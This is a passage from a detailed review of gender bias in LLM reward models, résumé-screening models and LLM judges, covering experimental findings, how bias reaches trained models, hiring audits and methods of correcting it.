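The results for "they" also depended on whether the models were given the instruction. Without it, only Eurus-RM strongly preferred "they" to both "she" (83% of pairs) and "he" (86%). With it, all five models preferred "they" to both, though INF-ORM barely preferred it to "she". These comparisons also partly test grammar, since using "they" changes "was" to "were" in 34 of the 240 sentences.

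### Responses that begin "I am a woman"

An explicit statement of gender can have a much larger effect than a pronoun. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of a response and measured how the scores changed. The sentence is in the response, not the user's question, so it describes whoever is answering.

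The researchers trained reward models from seven base models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. Four of the datasets came from Reddit forums on legal advice, simple explanations, human resources and academic life, where upvotes showed which of two answers people preferred. The others were Anthropic's full collection of preferences between machine-written responses and the harmlessness part of that collection alone. The reward models read both responses in a single text, once in each order, which reduces the influence of which response comes first.

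The first measure, the win rate, compares a response with itself under two different openings. An unbiased model should choose each version half the time. In the legal advice data, a reward model based on Llama 2 7B chose as follows:

| Comparison of identical answers | Share won by the first version (%) |
|---|---|
| "I am a woman." against no opening | 98.8 |
| "I am a man." against no opening | 93.0 |
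| "I am a woman." against "I am a man." | 90.5 |

Both openings beat no opening, so some of the effect comes from adding any personal remark. Only the last comparison isolates gender. It does not show that gender has a large effect on the score, because even a very small difference decides the winner when two answers are otherwise identical.

The second measure better shows the size of the bias. Kumar and colleagues added different openings to the better and the worse of two real answers and recorded how often the model still chose the better one. Without any opening, it did so about 79% of the time. This rose to about 85% when the better answer began "I am a woman." and the worse one "I am a man.", and fell to about 70% when the openings were reversed. The stated gender could therefore outweigh the content of the answer in a substantial minority of cases. In the human resources data, the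 same reversal lowered accuracy to 47%, slightly below chance.

The preference for "I am a woman." appeared in all four Reddit datasets and with every base model large enough to learn the task well. In Anthropic's data, the models preferred no opening, probably because a personal statement looks out of place in a machine-written response. They preferred the woman's opening to the man's only slightly, if at all. The base models' preferences differed before training but became similar after training on the Reddit data, which suggests that the preference for the woman's opening came mainly from that data.

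Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the openings are artificial, since users do not normally write this way and developers do not collect preference data containing such sentences. They treat the openings as a diagnostic tool and argue that similar information can reach a deployed model through earlier conversation, system instructions or a user's profile. That is plausible for information about the user, but the experiment changed the supposed identity of the respondent. It also did not test a neutral personal remark, such as "I am a teacher", so it does not show how much any other opening would have mattered.

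As a remedy, they propose training on extra copies of the data. They made three versions of each pair, added randomly chosen openings to both responses, and kept the original human choice as the correct answer, so the opening no longer helps predict which response people preferred. In Llama 2 7B, this brought the choice between "woman" and "man" close to even and greatly reduced the changes in accuracy, while normal accuracy stayed about the same. Training with openings about race also reduced the gender effect, but by less. They did not test whether the remedy works for names, pronouns or writing style.

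### Whether the bias reaches the trained model

A reward model can have two kinds of preference, and only one of them affects ordinary training. Suppose it scores two responses, A and B, to the same question from a woman and from a man:

| | A to the woman | B to the woman | A to the man | B to the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant preference for the man | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Preference between responses | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

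In the first row, every response to the man scores half a point higher than the same response to the woman. The extra half point has no effect under GRPO, a common training method that generates several responses to one prompt and scores each relative to the group's average. A scores one point above B for both men and women, so the model learns to give A to everyone. In the second row, it learns to give A to women and B to men. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets out this distinction and measures both kinds of preference in one reward model.

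A constant preference still matters if someone compares scores across prompts, for example to rank people by their separate conversations. In training, the concern is a preference between responses to the same prompt, which is what the tests with StereoSet, Winogender and the added openings all measure. Such a preference affects training only if the model being trained sometimes produces the favoured response. A reward for writing "I am a woman." has no effect on a chatbot that never writes it, but chatbots frequently have to choose pronouns and describe people, so preferences about those can affect training.

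The most direct evidence that a model can learn bias from the reward used to train it comes from Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*. They used descriptions of people with a female or male name and two possible jobs, one with a workforce at least 90% female and the other at most 10% female. They started with 400 preferences between recommendations and changed each one that went against the stereotype to match it, with a probability that rose in steps from 0 to 1, where every preference followed the stereotype.

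They trained five reward models on these preferences and had each one choose between two prepared recommendations for each of 2,000 new prompts. They then fine-tuned language models on the chosen recommendations. The more bias they had put into the preferences, the more often the resulting models recommended jobs by gender. These models also became more likely to recommend films according to whether women or men rated them higher, although the biased training examples covered only jobs.

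Rewards built from separately scored written criteria passed on little of the bias. One criterion penalised treating people differently by gender, but none could encode a preference for which gender should get which job.

Gaebler and colleagues injected the bias themselves, in some cases at levels that real preference data are unlikely to reach. The reward model could also always choose a stereotyped recommendation. The effect could be weaker or stronger in training where a model generates its own responses and repeatedly adjusts to their scores.

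Research on video generation has found a similar effect. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced gender preferences from human ratings of images to reward models and then to a video model tuned with them. Their prompts described "a person" doing something such as baking, and tuning with reward models that preferred men or women shifted the gender of the people in the videos. The effect may not be the same size in text, because choosing whom to show is simpler than writing a response.

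There is also a theoretical argument. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, present a proof that a reward model trained under a fairness constraint yields a language model at least as fair as an unconstrained one would, apart from a small error term. They also limit how much unfairness training can add:

unfairness after training ≤ unfairness before training + √(2 × KL)

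KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the model's probabilities. If KL is 0.02, training can add at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once KL reaches 0.5, the limit is 1, the whole scale, so the guarantee is useful only when training changes the model slightly. The experiments mostly used the reward model to score the options of multiple-choice questions or to choose among responses that a language model had already written, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a language model is trained on the reward.

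None of these studies tests whether the gender preferences found in a widely used reward model, such as Skywork or ArmoRM, carry over to a chatbot trained with it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez list this as a limitation of their own study. A preference for the stereotype in 64% of test pairs could have a large effect on a chatbot trained hard to get high scores, or very little if other qualities of a response count for much more.

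## LLMs that score job applicants

Researchers have tested LLMs as résumé screeners many times, with results that appear to conflict. Some studies found that LLMs favour women, others found that they favour men, and a large study from November 2026 found almost no average gap between the two. Much of the conflict arises because the studies used different jobs, models and questions.

### Scores that favour women

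*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests. The researchers created about 361,000 résumés with random work experience, education and skills, and added names that signalled gender and race. Five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the résumés from 0 to 100. Because the qualifications were random, women and men were equally qualified on average, so the researchers could compare their average scores without making a male and a female copy of each résumé.

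The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, and scored Black men lower. An and colleagues estimate that these biases would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points if an employer hired everyone above a certain score. With so many résumés, even a very small gap can be statistically significant. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a test this large could detect a gap of a tenth of a point. Still, the researchers argue in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that such biases could affect hundreds of thousands of workers.

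Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes other experiments with similar results. Researchers changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts, and the LLMs rated women and people of colour above white men.

*JobFair* (2024) tested how ten LLMs scored real, anonymised résumés from healthcare, finance and construction. Seven of them gave men significantly lower scores in at least one industry, and the bias against men was strongest in healthcare.

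*JobFair* separates level bias, a difference in average outcomes, from spread bias, a difference in how uncertain the outcomes are. Suppose every woman scores 7, while half of the men score 5 and the other half 9. Both groups average 7, but an employer who interviews everyone who scores at least 8 will interview only men.

### Choosing between two CVs

For *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had LLMs write ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations, without names or gender cues. Rozado then gave 22 LLMs a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each model compared the same CVs again in a new session, with the names swapped.

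The models compared each pair of CVs twice, with the male and female names swapped the second time. A model that judged only the CVs would pick the same CV both times, and so choose the woman once and the man once. Over 30,690 decisions, the models chose women in 56.9% of cases, and all 22 models significantly favoured women. Out of every 100 pairs of CVs, there were about 14 more in which a model chose the woman twice than in which it chose the man twice. Neither a model's size nor training in step-by-step reasoning made a measurable difference.

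Most of the models also tended to pick the candidate listed first. Men and women were listed first equally often, so this position bias cannot explain the preference for women and probably made it look smaller.

When the same models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored slightly higher, but the difference was negligible. The two results are compatible because a model that gives both CVs an 8 must still pick one when it has to choose, and a very slight preference for a woman's name may decide it. The 56.9% reflects how often the name decided the choice, so it doesn't measure how many points the name was worth.

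### Recommendations that favour men

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) also used a forced choice, but most of their models preferred men. They gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 real job advertisements from India and asked, for each one, whether to interview a man or an equally qualified woman. The preference for men was strongest for better-paid jobs. But the models differed widely, with Ministral recommending the woman for 1.4% of the advertisements and Gemma for 87.3%.

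These models received only the job and the candidates' genders, not résumés, so they had little except stereotypes to base an answer on. The result is good evidence of which gender a model associates with a job, but weaker evidence of how it would treat two detailed applications. A strong association can have little effect on a model's decisions, as Abdullah X found with Chilean surnames.

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Brookings Institution, 2025), Wilson and Caliskan studied programs that search for suitable résumés. An embedding model turns each résumé and job description into a vector, much as word2vec does with a word. The program then ranks the résumés by how similar their vectors are to the job description's. The researchers added different names to more than 500 résumés and compared how often the program selected each racial and gender group for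 jobs in nine occupations.

Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%, with no clear difference in the rest. These are shares of tests, so they are not comparable with Rozado's 56.9%, which is a share of decisions. The racial difference was larger, with white names ahead in 85.1% of tests. How common a name was also affected the ranking, so gender may not fully explain the gap between men's and women's names.

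Salary recommendations have tended to favour men too. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), Llama 3 suggested significantly different salaries for men's and women's names in 12 of 28 occupations. The salaries were lower for women's names in 11 of those occupations and higher only for poets. GPT-3.5 showed significant differences in just four occupations.

### Résumés for 98 occupations

*Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, is the study with the near-zero average. It tests LLMs as both writers and evaluators of résumés. Elass (2024) preregistered the design in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. In the design's three conditions, the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, told that the job seeker is a man, or given no information about gender.

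Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, with each model writing 60 per occupation. LLMs then rated how well the candidates suited the job and recommended salaries.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that even before the résumés were scored, the models more often described women in them as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely earn anyone a promotion. Stanford University (2025) reports a different stereotype in an earlier experiment, in which ChatGPT wrote women's résumés as if the women were younger and less experienced, and gave older men higher ratings.

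The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a separate program to guess which gender each résumé was written for. It was right 81% of the time. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed similar references from biographies, a classifier was right at most 68% of the time. The texts and classifiers were different, but one possible reason for the gap is that LLMs write about women and men in more stereotyped ways than people write about themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that the 81% does not measure how well an employer could guess a real applicant's gender.

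The table combines figures from Antipov, Bot Mutiny and SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of experts' reactions to the study.

| Outcome | Occupations | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Score | At most 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
| Score | More than 80% women | Higher by about as much |
| Score | All 98 | Almost no difference |
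| Chance of passing the first selection | Less than 10% women | 4.8 percentage points lower |
| Recommended salary, with gender stated | All 98 | 1.6% lower |

The average score gap is close to zero because the gaps in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations cancel out. The salary gap does not cancel out this way. On a monthly salary of $5,000, women would get about $79 less, or roughly $950 a year, and could get as much as about $186 less a month in the occupations with the largest real pay gaps. These differences are far smaller than the real gender pay gap, but an applicant who asks an LLM what salary to request may treat the answer as objective and ask for too little.

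A small difference in scores can have a larger effect on who gets an interview. Suppose men's scores average 75 with a standard deviation of 10, and women's scores are 2 points (about 2.7%) lower. If the cut-off is 75, half of the men pass but only 42% of the women. If the employer raises it until 10% of the men pass, about 7% of the women do. The gap is smaller, at 3 percentage points, but women's chance of passing is almost a third lower than men's. The 4.8 points in the study's simulation would also change with the cut-off.

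Two biases contribute to the score gap, one from the model that writes the résumé and one from the model that scores it. Let S(text, gender) be the average score for a résumé written for one gender and presented as belonging to a woman or a man. Then

S(woman's text, woman) − S(man's text, man) = [S(woman's text, woman) − S(woman's text, man)] + [S(woman's text, man) − S(man's text, man)]

The first bracket changes only the stated gender, as in a gender swap, and the second changes only the text. The researchers found that both the stated gender and the wording affected scores. A woman who uses an LLM to write her résumé could therefore lose points for both her gender and the résumé's wording when applying for a job in a male-dominated occupation.

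Giving the writing model detailed information about a candidate's education and experience reduced the differences in wording. The bias in scoring remained.

### Instructions to be neutral, and hidden names

Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Jadhav and colleagues found something similar with essay-marking models, which took off points for informal language even when told to ignore it. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, told SMC España that many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias.

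Asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation. This increase was over seven times the gap in the most male-dominated jobs, and it added to women's existing advantage in female-dominated jobs. Even a much milder instruction would not solve the problem. If women score 2.7% lower in one occupation and 2.7% higher in another, raising all women's scores by 2.7% removes the first gap and doubles the second.

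Hiding applicants' gender looks more promising, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B". Several models chose the men slightly more often because they tended to choose whoever was labeled "A". When Rozado alternated the letters, the models chose men and women equally often.

The names were the only gender cues in Rozado's CVs, so the equal result after they were removed confirms that the names caused the preference for women. It does not show that hiding names works on real résumés, which can contain other clues to gender. The 81% accuracy in the PNAS study shows how much gender information can remain in the wording, at least when an LLM wrote the résumé with a particular gender in mind.

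### Why the results differ

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | Task | Gender cue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score a résumé | Name | Women higher |
| Rozado | Choose between two CVs | Name | Women chosen in 56.9% of cases |
| Rozado | Score a CV | Name | Negligible difference |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose a man or a woman for a job | Stated gender | Most models favoured men |
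| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank résumés by similarity to the job | Name | Men ahead in most tests with a clear difference |
| *Automating inequality?* | Score a résumé | Stated gender | Direction depends on the occupation |

Carrasco Farré suggests that the occupational pattern explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. The choice of jobs can change a study's average. Suppose a model lowers women's scores by 2.7% in mostly male jobs and raises them by 2.7% in mostly female ones. In a study of 30 mostly male jobs and 10 mostly female ones, women would score 1.35% lower on average. With 10 mostly male jobs and 30 mostly female ones, the same model would seem to favour women by 1.35%.

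Several other studies found the same occupational pattern. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's models recommended women less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in those associated with women. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) gave an LLM more than 14,000 invented CVs modelled on the Mexican labour market and changed only the candidate's name and stated gender. Women applying to be truck drivers scored higher when presented as men, and men applying to be nurses or primary school teachers scored higher when presented as women. An exception was the job of chief financial officer, for which the model favoured women. Rozado's review of earlier work also mentions a 2024 audit by Lippens, in which ChatGPT's gender bias appeared in jobs unusual for the candidate's gender.

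But cancellation cannot explain all of the conflict. If occupational stereotypes were the only bias, models would have chosen men more often in some jobs. Instead, the models Rozado tested chose women more often in all 70 occupations, including heavily male ones, although the preference was not statistically significant for carpenters. An and colleagues also found a consistent advantage for women across job positions.

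The results fit together better if a model can have both a general preference for one gender and a tendency to follow occupational stereotypes. In a simple version of this idea, women's advantage in an occupation is

advantage = general preference + s × (women's share of the occupation − 0.5)

Here, s measures how strongly the model follows stereotypes. If s is 6% and the model has no general preference for either gender, women score 2.7% lower than men in an occupation that is 5% female and 2.7% higher in one that is 95% female, much as in the PNAS study. With the same s and a general preference of 4% for women, the model would favour women in both occupations, by 1.3% and 6.7%. With a 4% preference for men, it would favour men in both. No study has fitted this formula to all the results, but it explains how two models can follow the same stereotypes and still favour different genders overall.

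The general preference for men or women clearly varies between models, since Ministral and Gemma gave almost opposite answers about the same advertisements. It also seems to depend on the task. Mistral 7B, a small model from the company that makes Ministral, favoured women, as did the rest of Rozado's 22 models, but it had CVs to read while Ministral had only a job advertisement. The comparison is loose because the models differ too, but evidently not all open models are biased towards men.

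The overall result changed even within one research project. In an early summary of the work that led to the PNAS study, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that LLMs discriminated against women, most of all in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. In the published study, the average bias was close to zero. The team may have used newer models or a different selection of jobs, but the summary gives no figures that would show why the result changed.

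The gaps differ in size partly because of the format of the task. When models scored one résumé at a time, the gaps were small, whether they favoured women or men. Forced choices produced larger gaps, because a model must pick one candidate even when it would rate them almost equally. These results are still relevant to hiring, because a forced choice is much like using an LLM to pick the best of several similar candidates.

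How an application indicates gender also affects the results, but stating it explicitly does not consistently make models more careful. Adding a field such as "Gender: Female" to Rozado's CVs strengthened the preference for women. For occupations with large pay gaps in the PNAS study, replacing the stated gender with a name left women with lower salary recommendations in five of the six models, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite.

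*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) attributes the mixed evidence partly to researchers testing a single condition and rarely checking that their test can detect bias. This criticism applies most to findings of no bias. A model that gives nearly every CV an 8 will show no gender gap, but it will also fail to distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

### Comparison with human employers

Researchers have tested human employers in much the same way for decades, by sending out invented applications under different names and counting the replies. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 large companies. On average, the companies contacted men and women about equally often. But some favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across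 companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

The 1 to 3 point effect that An and colleagues estimated for LLMs is therefore about as large as the effects in this experiment. The 4.8-point effect in the PNAS study is somewhat larger, but it applies only to the most male-dominated occupations and comes from a simulated first selection rather than real replies.

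The direction of the bias is also partly similar. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2023) combined 85 field experiments from 1976 to 2020 and found that employers discriminated against men in stereotypically female jobs throughout the period. Discrimination against women in stereotypically male jobs had disappeared by about 2009 and, if anything, slightly reversed. The LLMs in the PNAS study still disadvantaged women in such jobs, so they do not seem to have simply copied how recruiters behave today. They may instead have learned from text that reflects who holds each job.

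When people screen applicants, a woman whom one company treats unfairly can apply to another that favours women. But if many companies use the same LLM with similar instructions, she may face the same bias at all of them.

### Audits by occupation

Some laws require checks on hiring software. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Its requirements for these systems apply from December 2, 2027, after a postponement described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

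Carrasco Farré argues that auditors should examine each occupation separately, because gaps in different occupations can cancel out. This is difficult with real applicants because it requires a large sample. If about half of all candidates pass the first selection, an auditor would need roughly 1,700 women and 1,700 men in one occupation for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.8 percentage points. If women make up a tenth of the applicants, the auditor would need about 17,000 applications in that occupation. An auditor who compares each résumé with a gender-swapped copy needs far fewer, but would miss a penalty for the way women's résumés are written.

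## Where evaluator bias comes from and which corrections work

Bias can enter an LLM evaluator at three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then train it on preference data. Finally, a user writes a prompt telling it what to evaluate. Experiments have traced gender bias to each of the first two stages. Changes to the prompt have mostly altered the size of a bias without removing it.

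### Pretraining text

Stereotypes in language models resemble those in their training text, but the resemblance does not prove that the text causes them. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by starting from saved copies of OLMo 2, an open model, editing the documents that came next in its training, and repeating that part of the training. This was possible because OLMo 2's developers publish its training documents in order, along with copies of the model saved during training.

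They first found WinoBias sentences that one saved copy of the model got right with the stereotypical pronoun but wrong with the other. For example, a model might link "he" to a developer but fail to link "she" to one. They then edited the batch of training text used just before that copy was saved. In every document that mentioned the occupation, they reversed its stereotypical pronouns, such as changing "he" to "she" in documents that mentioned developers, whether or not the pronoun referred to the developer.

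Retraining the preceding copy of the model on the edited text narrowed the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, for both male and female stereotypes, in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The gap was larger in the smaller model and shrank more there. Nadkarni and colleagues compared the result with a model retrained on the unedited documents and ran each version three times, so the change is good evidence that pronouns near job titles help cause the stereotype.

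They do not claim that these pronouns are the only cause. They edited only a short stretch of text early in training, 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, so the experiment does not show how long the improvement would last. They also measured coreference, which Marcuzzi and colleagues found to be a poor guide to how a model makes decisions about people. No one has yet edited pretraining text and measured the effect on essay marks or applicants' scores.

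### Preference data

The clearest evidence for the second stage comes from Gaebler and colleagues, who put stereotypes into preference data and found them again in the trained models. Demir and colleagues measured what an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, had learned. They used responses without gendered words and paired each one with two prompts that differed only in a person's gender. The reward model scored the response higher under the male prompt in 73.8% of comparisons, and the average gap was 0.236 in favour of men.

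The size of this gap means little by itself, but it is more than half the average absolute gap of 0.437, so the differences were mostly in one direction.

A constant bonus for male prompts would not affect ordinary training, but the gap also depended on which prompt the response was written for. Responses written for the male prompt scored 0.379 higher when paired with that prompt than with the female one. Responses written for the female prompt also scored higher with the male prompt, but only by 0.088. Half the difference between these figures, about 0.15, is a bonus for matching the response to the gender in the prompt. This bonus does affect training, because it rewards a model for answering women and men differently.

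To see the effect, Demir and colleagues used this reward model to train a small language model. They had first prepared it on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people, and at that point it treated demographic groups almost alike. Training with the reward model made its answers more helpful but also widened the gaps between groups in its yes-or-no decisions about people.

### The evaluation prompt

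Prompts that ask for fairness have not worked well. Asking for gender-neutral treatment barely changed the scores in the large résumé study, and defining hate speech in the prompt to include attacks based on sex did not clearly reduce the number of missed attacks on women.

Changing how strictly a judge marks can have more effect, at least on biases other than gender. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven LLM judges score answers from 1 to 10, then score the same answers with an irrelevant change, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Unfavourable changes lowered GPT-4.1's scores by an average of 0.75 points when the prompt asked it to be fair, and by 0.36 points when the prompt told it to be very strict and reserve scores of 7 or more for exceptional answers. Relative to the spread of the scores, the improvement was smaller, from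 0.49 to 0.35 standard deviations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

This study covered seven biases, but not gender. The closest was "diversity", tested by adding notes describing the author as, for example, an "LGBTQ+ advocate" or a "known extremist". In Llama 3.1 8B, the favourable notes lowered scores by 0.19 points and the unfavourable ones by 0.94.

### Inside a biased judge

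Xu and colleagues also looked for these biases inside three open models. Each layer of an LLM represents text as a list of numbers, 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers subtracted the list for an original answer from the list for the same answer with an irrelevant change. The differences for any one type of bias pointed in similar directions.

They then added such a direction, v, to the judge's internal numbers, h, while it scored an unaltered answer:

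h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. Adding the direction for negative reviews shifted the scores by 3.43 points on average, even though the answers contained no reviews. A random direction of the same length shifted them by only 0.31. Subtracting a bias direction removed between 52% and 62% of the distortion for the three biases in this test. The directions can therefore control biased scoring, although Xu and colleagues do not claim that this is the only way judges normally produce biased scores.

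The same directions can help detect unfairly lowered scores. Given one fair score and one unfairly lowered score, a simple program that used the directions would identify the lowered one about 82% of the time, compared with 63% for an LLM that read only the text. These results come from three sets of questions that the researchers had not used to find the directions.

It is uncertain whether this would work for gender. Xu and colleagues found the directions from cases in which the irrelevant change moved the score by at least 2 points, and a gender swap usually has a much smaller effect. Gender can also raise scores for one occupation and lower them for another, so a single direction may not capture the bias. In word vectors, removing one gender direction left the words clustered by gender. Changing a judge's internal numbers also requires full access to the model, which providers of commercial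 LLMs do not allow. Xu and colleagues present the method as an experiment, not a correction.

### Removing the cue or averaging over both versions

Two corrections need neither retraining nor access to the model's internals. One removes the gender cues before the evaluator reads the text. The other has the evaluator assess a female and a male version of the text and averages the results. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) tested both on gender, using biographies of attorneys and paralegals.

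In the averaging method, a second LLM rewrites the biography so that there is one version for each gender. If p is the evaluator's probability that the person is an attorney, the final result is

w × p(male version) + (1 − w) × p(female version)

The simplest choice is w = 0.5. Suppose the job details in a biography justify a 90% probability that the person is an attorney, and the evaluator learned from equal numbers of attorneys and paralegals, where 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. It would then give about 99.4% to the male version of the biography and 32.1% to the female one. The average is 65.8%, whichever gender the original biography had.

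This removes the effect of the gender cue, but the resulting 65.8% is well below the correct 90%. Equal weights still rank the candidates correctly, because each gender shifts the log-odds of every biography by the same amount. An employer who interviews the top ten candidates is unaffected, but one who interviews everybody above 80% would miss this attorney.

The ideal weight is the share of men among training biographies with the same job details. In this example, it is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%, which gives the correct weighted average of 90%. In practice, the user does not know this share, so Matton and colleagues estimate it from the probability the evaluator assigns to each version's text. This again requires access that some commercial models do not provide.

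The study tested six open models with up to 12 billion parameters on 582 biographies. One part trained the models on data with a 95% association between gender and occupation, then reversed the association in the test. The table shows how often a model ranked a random attorney above a random paralegal, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Method | Trained to be biased, on whole texts | Trained to be biased, on labels only | No extra training |
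|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.271 | 0.378 | 0.762 |
| Gender cues removed | 0.919 | 0.942 | 0.785 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.913 | 0.945 | 0.792 |
| Average with estimated weights | 0.930 | 0.814 | 0.793 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 0.938 | 0.945 | – |

Both corrections brought the deliberately biased models close to the results of training on balanced data. For models without extra training, which are more like the evaluators people use, the gains were only 0.02 to 0.03. These models relied less on gender, so there was less to correct. The reversed test also exaggerates the benefit, because in most real data gender and occupation are not so strongly associated in the unexpected direction.

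Estimated weights worked badly in models trained only on labels. Training had changed how these models classified a biography but not the probability they assigned to its text, so those probabilities were a poor basis for estimating the weights. Equal weights are safer when the user does not know how the developer trained the evaluator.

Removing cues needs one rewrite and one evaluation per text. Averaging needs at least one rewrite and two evaluations, which roughly doubles the cost of running the evaluator. Matton and colleagues still prefer averaging as a default because a truly neutral version may not exist. In the fact-checking experiment by Chalehchaleh and colleagues, for example, GPT-4.1 Mini sometimes gave a different verdict for a neutral job title than for either gendered one.

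Neither method removes the effect of style. If a woman's biography contains more hedges than a man's, both versions of her biography will contain them, and an evaluator that penalizes hedges will give both lower scores. Averaging works only for numbers, so a teacher cannot average two pieces of written feedback, one addressed to Emily and the other to John.

### Training a model to treat both versions alike

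Demir and colleagues tried to prevent the bias during training instead. Their method changes the model that writes the responses but not the reward model. The method has been tested on gender and race, but not on a model used as a judge or marker.

The model writes 16 responses to a prompt about a woman and 16 to the same prompt about a man. A program rewrites the man's responses to be about a woman, for example by changing "he" to "she". The reward model then scores both sets under the woman's prompt. The process is repeated under the man's prompt, with the woman's responses rewritten to be about a man. Training adds a penalty for any difference between the averages:

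penalty = ½(A − B)² + ½(C − D)²

Under the woman's prompt, A is the average score of the woman's responses and B is the average score of the man's. Under the man's prompt, C is the average score of the man's responses and D is the average score of the woman's. If A is 5, B is 4, C is 6 and D is 5.5, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.125, or 0.625.

The reward model needs to score both sets under one prompt because it is itself biased toward male prompts. If it scored each set only under that set's original prompt, this bias could create a gap even between identical responses. The penalty would then push the model being trained to change responses that were already equal.

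Three LLM judges rated whether the trained models' free-text answers gave equal advice, made equal assumptions about ability, kept a consistent tone and avoided unnecessary remarks about gender or race. This method got the best ratings, and its answers were about as helpful as those from ordinary training. But it only slowed the growth of bias, and none of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it had been at the start. The ratings may also reflect the LLM judges' own biases.

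Two simpler methods caused new problems. One pushed the model to give every next word the same probability under both prompts. It did well on yes-or-no tests, but in longer answers the model inserted short phrases about the person's gender or race. The other averaged each response's reward under the two prompts, and the model began to add whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary about identity. Developers who check a correction only with yes-or-no questions could miss both problems.

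Training a model with only 4 billion parameters took about 30 hours per run on three large graphics processors. The word-swapping program doesn't change names or subtler cues, so the penalty doesn't directly address differences in how a model responds to names like Emily and John or to different writing styles.

### Training judges to ignore irrelevant cues

The most direct approach is to retrain the evaluator. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for 12 biases, including gender, and a training method meant to reduce them all.

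The gender test used 327 pairs of answers, with an identity statement, such as "I am a woman", added to the better answer. The share of correct verdicts that became wrong ranged from 8.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 35.2% for one reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and reward models were generally more sensitive than general-purpose LLMs. Only one answer in each pair had an identity statement, so these figures have the same weaknesses as those of Ye and colleagues and do not show a preference for either gender.

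For the training data, GPT-4o wrote extra answers that contained errors but also had an attractive, irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone or an identity cue. Some judges were trained to write a correct verdict despite these features, and reward models were trained to score the good answer above all the bad ones. The table shows results averaged over the biases in the test.

| Judge | Training data | Correct verdicts overturned (%) | Accuracy without added cues (%) | Accuracy with added cues (%) |
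|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, written verdicts | Ordinary | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, written verdicts | With misleading cues | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward model | Ordinary | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward model | With misleading cues | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Ordinary | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | With misleading cues | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 |

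The share of overturned verdicts fell sharply, but the last two columns suggest that the judges had not learned to ignore the cues. A judge that ignored them would be about equally accurate with and without them, but all three judges were more accurate with them after the new training. They may have learned to treat the cues as signs of a bad answer, since GPT-4o had put them in bad answers. Alternatively, adding the cues may have made the worse answers in the test easier to recognise.

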